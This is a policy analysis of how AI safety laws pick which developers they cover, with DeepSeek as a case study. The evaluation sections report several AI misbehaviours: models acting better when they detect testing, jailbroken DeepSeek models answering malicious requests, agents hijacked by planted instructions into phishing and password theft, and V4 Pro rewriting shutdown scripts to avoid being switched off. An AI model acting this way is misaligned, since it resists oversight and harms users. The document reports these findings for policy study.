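The table assumes chips capable of 10^15 operations a second, 40 percent utilization and a price of $2 an hour.

| Operations | Where the figure comes from | Chip-hours | Cost |
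|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | President Biden's 2023 executive order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 69,000 | $140,000 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act; Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 | California, New York and Illinois | 69 million | $140 million |
| 10^27 | David Sacks's estimate for leading models | 690 million | $1.4 billion |

These costs could easily be off by a factor of two. At $3 an hour and 30 percent utilization, training a model up to the state compute line costs about $280 million. With the original price and utilization, the cost falls to about $70 million if the developer trains with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, because many chips then run twice as fast.

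The biological line is by far the cheapest to reach, and a university laboratory could afford the $140,000. President Trump has since revoked the order that set this line, and the state laws have no counterpart because they cover only general-purpose models. If a specialized biological model can be dangerous at that scale, neither a compute line of 10^26 nor any proposed spending test would cover its developer.

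### How quickly the same capability gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Efficiency has improved faster for language models, at threefold a year according to an older estimate cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

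The most recent estimate is about sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then related that score, C, to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much a given increase in compute raises capability, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To separate the two, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Meta trained the different sizes in a generation with the same methods, so differences in score should mostly reflect compute. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or roughly 6.

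Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. The table shows how the requirements change for a capability that takes 10^26 operations and $140 million today.

| Years from now | Operations needed, at sixfold a year | Cost, with cheaper chips too | Cost if algorithms improve only threefold a year |
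|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $140 million | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $18 million | $36 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2.3 million | $9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $300,000 | $2.4 million |

At the sixfold rate, the capability would drop below Europe's 10^25 line in about 15 months. But Ho and colleagues' range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mainly because the three Llama generations gave very different values of k. The drop would take seven months at the 50-fold rate and would never happen without improvement.

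The later rows of the table are the least reliable. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help large runs more than small ones. In an invented example, a technique improves efficiency fourfold at 10^25 operations but only 1.1-fold at 10^20. The developer may therefore get less from each new technique as the run needed for a given capability shrinks. Ho and colleagues also mention this possibility but did not have enough data to test it.

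Progress may also have sped up since their data ended. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate measures how fast the best models improve, not how fast old capabilities get cheaper, though better algorithms contribute to both.

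### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the clearest evidence so far that the American line is already too high. His post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The totals include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN's LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

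According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26 operations. Such a company could earn tens of billions of dollars a year and have no duties under the catastrophic-risk rules in California, New York or Illinois.

Anthropic itself probably still counts as a frontier developer, because the "most" in the disclosure allows for exceptions and one larger run is enough to qualify. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread, thinks the disclosure is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. These are outside guesses, and Nesov had previously overestimated the compute used to train some of the Opus models.

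However, most of the rules do not cover a frontier developer's smaller models. In California, Anthropic could release a record-setting Claude trained with 8 × 10^25 operations without having to publish a transparency report for it or cover it in the company's safety framework. The whistleblower rules would then be the main protection.

In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says that relying on the 10^26 line alone has already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside the rules. He also says that Anthropic's proposed line of 10^25 might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That would count against the suspicion that Anthropic wants the lower line to burden smaller rivals, though a large company can bear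 the burden more easily.

The disclosure also weakens Sacks's objection. Some developers may well use the 10^27 operations he attributes to leading models, but training a frontier model evidently does not require that many.

If frontier models keep moving below 10^26, the July FRONTIER Act's ban on lowering the line would become a serious handicap for the regulator.

### Whether a small lab could do the same

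The cost of a final training run leaves out failed experiments, research staff and data preparation, so a cheap final run at Anthropic does not prove that a small lab could build the same model. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, even though the final run uses less of it than outsiders had assumed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how these inputs combine:

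Progress in algorithms ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

By this formula, a lab with the same researchers but a tenth of the experimental compute makes progress about 35 percent as fast. A lab trying to discover the leaders' methods on its own would therefore have to spend heavily on experiments, and a spending test could catch it even if its final training run was small. This is an advantage of counting all AI spending rather than the operations in one run.

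A follower can skip most of those experiments if it learns the methods from published papers, staff who change jobs, or theft. At the rates in the table above, a lab could match today's 10^26-operation model in a year for $18 million, far below the $100 million in annual training costs at which ARI's test begins. DeepSeek is the best-known example of a lab with low reported training costs.

The leading companies take this possibility seriously. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. As long as such information stays secret, followers will probably be slower and spend more than the table implies.

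A lab that builds a dangerous model a year or two after the leaders would therefore be the likeliest to slip under both lines.

### Capability that operations don't measure

Training compute was a better guide to capability when developers improved models mainly by pretraining them on more text. Much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its capability index began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

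Kaplan's data show how large the effect can be. He compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning (lower is better). Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 149, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. Small differences mean little because the scores come from different test settings and the companies measure loss on different text. The scores also don't indicate how many operations the reinforcement learning took. But they do show that two models with similar pretraining can differ greatly in capability.

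California counts the computing operations used in reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving operations from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But a developer can reach the same capability with fewer total operations, and so stay below the compute line, if well-designed reinforcement learning tasks add more capability per operation than pretraining on more text would.

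The legal compute lines do not count computation used after training, such as when a user has a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a piece of software in 5 percent of attempts. The chance that sixty independent attempts would find it is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. Repeated attempts work well for hacking because an attacker can check at once whether an attack succeeded. They help much less with a biological weapon, where checking each answer could take weeks in a laboratory.

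Distillation is the hardest of these routes to cover with a compute line. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model acquires some of the larger one's abilities without repeating its training. If a company used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model and 10^25 to train a small one on its outputs, only the 10^25 would probably count toward the small model's total. The company would be a frontier developer because of the large model, but it could keep that model in-house and sell the small one without a transparency report. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the final training run gives too little information about where such models' capabilities came from.

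A different company could also distill the large model by buying access and training its own model on the answers, and it might never come near the line. Anthropic proposes that developers monitor for unauthorized distillation and that governments create channels for reporting it, which could reveal some of the companies that size and compute tests would miss.

### What belongs in the count

Even a developer that wants to comply may be unsure whether it has crossed 10^26 operations, because California's text doesn't make clear whether all the computation in reinforcement learning counts. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts and then learns from them, and both steps take computation. Suppose a lab uses 6 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, 5 × 10^25 on generating attempts and 10^25 on learning from them. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 if generating the attempts counts and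 7 × 10^25 if it doesn't.

Synthetic data raises a similar problem. A lab may use one model to generate text for training another, and the statute doesn't mention the operations used to generate it. Counting them would bring distilled models closer to the compute line. It would also require the lab to record how it produced each dataset, including any text it discarded.

Read literally, the rule on later modifications in California's SB 53 might make a startup a frontier developer if it downloaded a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning it. SB 1047 covered a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 has no such minimum, so a court or the legislature may eventually have to decide whether it covers these startups.

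The law also counts all operations equally, though an 8-bit operation is less precise than a 16-bit one and usually costs about half as much. A developer close to the compute line would have a reason to use fewer, more precise operations.

Officials can't resolve any of this from public information. Labs usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledges that publishing Anthropic's had a downside. A confidential declaration from every developer above, say, 10^24 operations would help, and preparing one would take a small lab little time if the counting rules were clear.

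### Pretraining loss as a substitute

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that labs use pretraining loss to set common limits on how fast they advance. His plan was meant to slow the leading labs, but loss might also seem a natural replacement for training operations in deciding which firms a law covers. It reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, and a developer knows it before reinforcement learning begins.

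Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would stop the weaker GPT-4.5 but allow the stronger o3. He also expects developers to distort the measure. A lab could, for example, change how training ends so that its loss looks worse but the finished model is no worse. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the lab would give up almost nothing. Radar Digital reports METR's finding that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025, while capability scores have not sped up to match. A loss threshold would therefore have to move often, and nobody yet knows how to convert loss into capability scores.

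### Testing for capability directly

A capability test would catch a dangerous model no matter how few operations its training took. The simplest version would use a general index like the one Ho and colleagues built. Kaplan argues that an index would be harder to game than loss, because developers would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores. But a general score can hide specific strengths, including dangerous ones. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that used images.

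Tests of specific dangers are closer to the law's purpose but harder to run. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and evaluators measure how much access improves the success rate. This takes participants, specialists and time, so it suits a few leading models better than every startup release. Shorter question-and-answer tests can identify models that clearly lack the relevant knowledge, but a high score doesn't prove that a model would help anyone build a weapon.

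Tests for loss of control can also mislead because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. 机器之心 reports that in Anthropic's audit of four recent models, Fable 5.2 had the lowest rate of misaligned behavior but also showed the most awareness of being evaluated. Some of its good results may therefore be due to that awareness.

Few organizations can run this work well. In its June framework, Anthropic concedes that no mature system of independent evaluation exists and proposes giving developers six months after a law passes to engage a qualified evaluator. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Even with unusually deep access for its October assessment of research speed, METR found that much of the evidence had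 several plausible interpretations.

Capability tests are also hard to apply before training ends. Evaluators can test partly trained versions of a model, and Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but neither method reliably predicts what later reinforcement learning will add. A law could follow the May 2024 version of SB 1047 and base duties on the performance a developer should reasonably expect, so that they could begin before training ends. But a developer could argue that it reasonably expected weak performance, and capability triggers already give developers a reason to avoid examining their models closely.

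For now, capability tests work better as a second stage than as the only way to decide which developers the rules cover. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations could run a standard set of short tests, with outside checks, and those with worrying results would take on the heavier duties. If the tests cost $200,000, they would add about 1.4 percent to the cost of a $14 million training run, which a small lab could afford. If dangerous models one day cost $300,000 to train, the same tests would add about two-thirds to the cost, and officials would also have many more developers to find.

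### How many models the lines will cover

A fixed line can also become too broad. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. They expected the number of new models above each line to grow every year. The number of developers would be smaller, because one company can produce several models. The forecast predates Anthropic's disclosure, which suggests outsiders have been overestimating the compute behind some models.

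Cheaper chips alone would bring small firms over these lines slowly. If prices fall 1.3-fold a year, a run of 10^26 operations will still cost about $37 million in five years, and one of 10^25 about $4 million. Sacks's warning that a 10^25 line would "eventually" reach most of Silicon Valley is plausible on that timescale, especially if startups' budgets grow. The revenue and spending conditions in Anthropic's framework would still exempt most of those startups, including any that build something dangerous on a small budget.

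Kumar and Manning also considered a moving line that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. They expected it to cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year. But if the largest run is 10^27 operations, as Sacks estimates, the line would now be 10^26, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it.

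## DeepSeek as a test of size-based exemptions

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, shows that a developer can have tiny sales and a powerful model. Its sales were roughly $7 million in 2025. In April 2026 it released V4 Pro, which US government testers placed about eight months behind the best American models. A California startup with the same sales and a comparable model would have had at most the lighter duties.

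### Who pays for DeepSeek

DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026, when it raised more than $7 billion (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed the most. According to 金融界's *DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划10月底前完成第二轮融资* (2026), he put in about 20 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion) of the 51 billion total. The internet company Tencent added about 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL and its investment arm about 5 billion.

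A second round in October raised $15.8 billion from nearly 30 investors and valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan, about $92 billion. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* reports that 27 percent came from state-owned investors.

DeepSeek released the models that made it well known before it received any of this money. It released V3 in December 2024, the reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and the first version of V4 in April 2026, according to its running list of releases (DeepSeek, 2025). A test based on how much a company has raised from investors would have missed all three.

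DeepSeek's revenue was very small until recently. It took in $70.7 million from January through July 2026, about ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. A large price increase in August helped bring its annualized revenue to $1 billion by late September, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*.

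DeepSeek's revenue was low partly by choice. Its popular chatbot is free and carries no advertising, so nearly all its income comes from developers who pay to connect their software to its models through an API. Liang told investors that raising revenue was not a priority, according to 张 in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*.

### A rough floor for its spending

DeepSeek is famous for cheap training runs, but a spending test would count much more than the cost of those runs. The company's sales figures allow a very rough estimate of what it spends on computing for new models.

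张 reports a gross margin of 82.9 percent on API sales in the first seven months of 2026. Serving those customers therefore cost about $12 million, or $21 million a year at the same pace. DeepSeek uses more than 70 percent of its computing power to train new models and less than 30 percent to run existing ones. If computing costs the same for both purposes, training costs at least 2.3 times as much as running the models:

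Training ≥ (70 ÷ 30) × $21 million ≈ $48 million a year

This estimate leaves out the free chatbot, which also takes up some of the 30 percent. If the chatbot costs as much to run as the API, the floor rises to about $97 million. The chatbot would have to cost about 20 times as much to run as the API for training costs to reach $1 billion.

The true figure could be well above the minimum, because "more than 70 percent" might mean 90 percent and the minimum excludes salaries. Still, DeepSeek plausibly spent about $100 million a year on training before it had outside investors, and these figures give no reason to think it spent close to $1 billion.

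### How far behind the frontier it is

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is the US government's main body for testing AI models. CAISI (2026) ran V4 Pro and several American models on nine benchmarks in five fields. It then combined the results using a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

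The method estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures. On the resulting scale, a model that is 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
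| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means its odds of completing a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro nearly matched it in mathematics and science but solved fewer than half as many hacking challenges, and the hacking gap matters most for a catastrophic-risk law.

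DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about as good as models released two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, and two of them used non-public tasks, which developers had less opportunity to train for.

A more flattering comparison from the autumn has the same problem, because a gap in benchmark points can't be converted into months. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, came sixth on LiveBench, a general benchmark, with 81.1 points against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) relays a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the gap between the best Chinese and American models fell from 15 percent early in the year to 3 percent.

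Like DeepSeek, the Chinese developer Z.ai combines low revenue with a strong model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, about a fifth of California's threshold.

### Which tests would cover it

V4 Pro's results don't show whether DeepSeek has crossed the 10^26 threshold, because some of the Anthropic models that set records in 2026 were below it. If DeepSeek has never crossed it, the company has no duties under the three state laws, despite its $92 billion valuation. It could now easily afford a training run of that size, which costs roughly $140 million.

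The table assumes that DeepSeek has passed each test's compute line, where there is one, and that the law applies to foreign companies.

| Test for duties | When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 | During 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| California: more than $500 million in revenue the previous year | No | Too close to call |
| Great American AI Act draft: more than $50 million in revenue for any duties | Probably not | Yes |
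| FRONTIER Act (July), large tier | Probably not | Probably |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: more than $1 billion a year in AI spending, including planned spending | Possibly | Probably |
| Anthropic: more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI spending | Probably not | Probably |
| ARI: $100 million a year on training | Possibly | Almost certainly |
| EU systemic-risk rules: no size test | Yes | Yes |

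Whether DeepSeek enters California's upper tier in 2027 depends on its revenue in the last five months of 2026. Annualized revenue of $1 billion is about $83 million a month. If DeepSeek earned that much every month from August through December, its total for the year would be $487 million, just under the $500 million threshold, and it would stay in the lower tier until at least January 2028. If it earned only $50 million in August and $83 million in September, but sales then grew 10 percent a month, the total would be about $507 million, and it would enter the upper tier in January 2027.

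Whether DeepSeek is exempt in California could depend on its affiliates' revenue. The state adds the revenue of companies under common control, so revenue from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, would count if Liang controls both. If the fund managed $10 billion and charged a 2 percent fee, it would add $200 million, which would not have been enough to put DeepSeek over the revenue threshold in 2025 but would be in 2026. If the fund also kept a fifth of its clients' profits, a 20 percent gain would add another $400 million, enough to put DeepSeek over the threshold even in 2025. DeepSeek's safety duties would then depend partly on the fund's trading results from the previous year.

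Tencent's far larger revenue would not count. In the June round, every outside investor except a national AI fund had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, and 金融界 reports that the investors in the partnership received no votes in DeepSeek. Ball's draft statute would not count them as affiliates either, however much they had paid, because it sets the threshold at 25 percent of voting interests. A company that wanted to keep rich investors' revenue out of the calculation could copy this structure.

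A spending test would also need reliable accounts, and DeepSeek had no chief financial officer until at least September. It has been preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, which would make its revenue and research budget much easier to check.

### What the safety tests found

CAISI's first evaluation, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In a simulated environment,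 hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service did not affect the results. Closed models such as GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only through services their developers control, so some of the difference in results may come from those services and not from the models. But the downloaded version is the relevant one for someone planning an attack.

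Later tests measured the filters' effect. DeepSeek commissioned an evaluation of the August version of V4 Pro from Concordia AI, a safety organization that runs China's first third-party platform for monitoring frontier AI risks. The two agreed on payment in advance, and DeepSeek could not change the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, with and without additional guardrails.

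The evaluators found that the model helps people find and exploit software flaws but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help with laboratory troubleshooting. In all five areas it was less capable than the best closed and open models.

Its protections were weaker than that ranking might suggest. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Concordia AI warns that the model often recognized the shutdown benchmark as a test, so those percentages may not predict its behavior elsewhere. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek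 AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety group had similarly found that DeepSeek's latest model had better controls than its predecessors but could still disable software meant to shut it down.

DeepSeek paid for the Concordia study, but a developer in California's lower tier would not have to publish anything like it. EU rules may be one reason a Chinese company wanted the study, since the title uses the EU's term "systemic risk."

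### What its history says about size

People who think a developer's size doesn't indicate its risk can cite DeepSeek, which built V4 after a year in which its revenue was about one-seventieth of California's threshold. This is strong evidence against a revenue test, but much weaker evidence that a poor company can build a near-frontier model, because DeepSeek's founder could put $3 billion into a single funding round.

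Supporters of a spending test can therefore argue that DeepSeek was never small by the measure that matters, its spending on AI. This is clearly true now, because the company has raised about $23 billion since June 2026 and would pass $1 billion by spending 5 percent of that on AI in a year. The argument is weaker for the years when DeepSeek built its reputation. The rough estimate above suggests that a $100 million threshold might have covered it before June 2026, but a $1 billion threshold might well have covered it too late. A legislature that wants to cover the next DeepSeek before it becomes rich would need the lower threshold, and would have to accept covering a larger number of harmless companies.

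### The foreign-competition argument

Another argument for exempting small developers is that, even though they can be dangerous, burdening American ones would lead their customers to switch to Chinese companies with open models. The United States would then face the same risks with less influence over the developers.

DeepSeek is a serious competitor. In 2025, NIST found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35 percent less. But by May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. The newer V4.1-Flash costs $0.60 per million output tokens (pieces of text) off-peak, according to Franzen (2026) in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. Anyone can download the model's weights and use them commercially under the MIT license.

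American catastrophic-risk rules did not cause DeepSeek's success. Downloads of its models had already grown by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, the month California enacted the first such law.

The cost of compliance is also small compared with the price differences in this market. If a startup with $100 million in revenue spent $2 million a year on the full duties, it could pass on the whole cost by raising prices 2 percent. In August, DeepSeek raised its API prices to between 2.3 and 4.5 times their previous level, and Liang told investors that customers had not left. He had an obvious reason to say so, and DeepSeek's prices remained among the lowest. Even so, a 2 percent increase would be unlikely to drive many customers to a foreign supplier.

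Delay is a better reason for concern. If an American startup leads its Chinese rivals by eight months and has to wait three months for the government to approve a release, it loses more than a third of its lead. The state laws require no such approval, so this argument is stronger against federal proposals that do, such as the MONITOR Act, than against a duty to publish a safety framework.

DeepSeek's open models also strengthen the marginal-risk argument for lighter duties, because anyone can download V4 Pro and run it without guardrails. An American startup would still need tests to show that its own model was weaker than V4 Pro in hacking, biology and chemistry.

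### What US law can do once weights are public

California's definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who trains a qualifying model, so it does not obviously exclude a company in China. A state could order DeepSeek to publish a safety framework, but it would struggle to inspect a Chinese data center or collect a fine from a company with no American assets. A penalty also would not remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

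US law can reach the American companies that handle those copies. DeepSeek put the August version of V4 Pro on Hugging Face on August 13, and NVIDIA was offering it on its own platform 11 days later (NVIDIA, 2026). A company that only hosts a model has not trained it, so the state laws' duties for developers would probably not apply. If V4 Pro took more than 10^26 operations to train, an American startup that fine-tunes it might be covered under the literal reading of California's counting rule, even though the state can't reach DeepSeek.

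In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in civilian federal procurement. Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that it is unclear how the order affects fine-tuned versions or models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Procurement rules can keep a model out of government offices, but they don't stop criminals from downloading it.

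China's own government could do more. Its commerce ministry has proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. But Brand and Lambert say the proposal would automatically approve open-source technology, so it would not limit DeepSeek's releases for now. Some Americans want a more confrontational policy. A commentary published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States should act directly to "degrade China's AI developers" while it gathers better evidence on their models' risks. Weakening the developers might slow future models but would leave existing ones in circulation.

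Testing is the only measure that requires no cooperation from the developer. CAISI published its results for V4 Pro on May 1, a week after DeepSeek released the model. The lag between countries can provide even earlier warning. If open Chinese models continue to trail the leading American models by about eight months, careful tests of the American models will show officials roughly what anyone may be able to download eight months later. To get this warning, the government needs results from whichever American developers are ahead, even if they are small.

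## What compliance costs a small developer, and what it does to competition

A small lab that has to test its models and report the results spends money and staff time, and sometimes faces delays. Published estimates of the costs are few and rough, but they suggest that any lab able to train a model with more than 10^26 operations can afford the paperwork. Staff time is harder for a small lab to spare, and a rule that held up a release could hurt it more than all the other duties combined.

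O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, separate the administrative costs of a rule, such as preparing reports, from its substantive costs, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. Substantive costs can be much larger. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that quality-control rules for nuclear plants account for 23 percent of what the plants pay for concrete and 41 percent of what they pay for steel. The state AI laws impose mostly administrative costs, because they set few standards for a developer's precautions but require the developer to describe them.

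### Estimates for reports and frameworks

The closest thing to an official American estimate of the compliance burden comes from a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 but never put into force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters to report every quarter. The agency expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) divides that total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. With only five companies, the figure would be 1,000. Trade groups told the agency that its total was much too low.

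Official estimates of this kind are often too low or too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 federal review of 200 of them, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several chatbots to estimate the hours needed to comply with the RAISE Act, based on the bill's text. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. They are weak evidence because the chatbots had no compliance records to draw on. They also cover the June 2025 bill, which according to Rinehart required outside audits that the amended law does not. At $200 an hour, a generous rate for a mix of lawyers and engineers, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000.

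*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) also repeats a figure common in European debates, €400,000, as the cost of bringing some AI systems into line with the AI Act. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank whose study was the source, had already objected to this use of its numbers. It had estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The top of that range plus a year's maintenance comes to about €400,000, but a company that already has such a system pays much less. The estimate also applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and not to frontier models. So does the European Commission's estimate, reported in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that the act would add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a high-risk system.

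### Estimates for testing

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The nonprofit published it to argue for stricter rules, and it covers a draft that was stricter than the final law. It assumes that five extra people, on San Francisco salaries, test each model for at least three months, and that the model fails its first outside evaluation and needs a second.

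The table's figures are for a single model. The last row compares the total with the cost of renting chips for a training run of 10^26 operations, about $140 million. The exchange rate used is $1.08 per euro.

| | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluations | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
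| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1.41 million |
| Share of investment, by The Future Society's reckoning | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |
| Share of the price of a rented training run | 64% | 7.6% | 1.1% |

The two shares differ because The Future Society assumes that the developer buys all its chips and servers, which costs nearly €2 billion at 10^26 operations. A startup is more likely to rent. But the rental price leaves out salaries, and adding the €41 million that The Future Society allows for a year's staff would lower the middle figure from 7.6 percent to about 1.8 percent. With either method, the share rises steeply as models get cheaper, because a model that takes a hundredth of the computation still costs more than half as much to test and document.

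The estimate probably understates a small lab's safety staffing costs, because it counts only testers hired in addition to a developer's existing safety team, and a new lab may not have one. Most of the documentation figure is the €330,000 from the estimate for high-risk systems, so the two are not fully independent.

### Audits and security

There is no standard price yet for the annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028, because there is no standard audit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds no standardized external audits of whether developers follow their safety frameworks. This is the main objection in *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) by NetChoice, a trade association, which told legislators that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. A supporter of the law, writing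 in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, also says that auditors need better methods.

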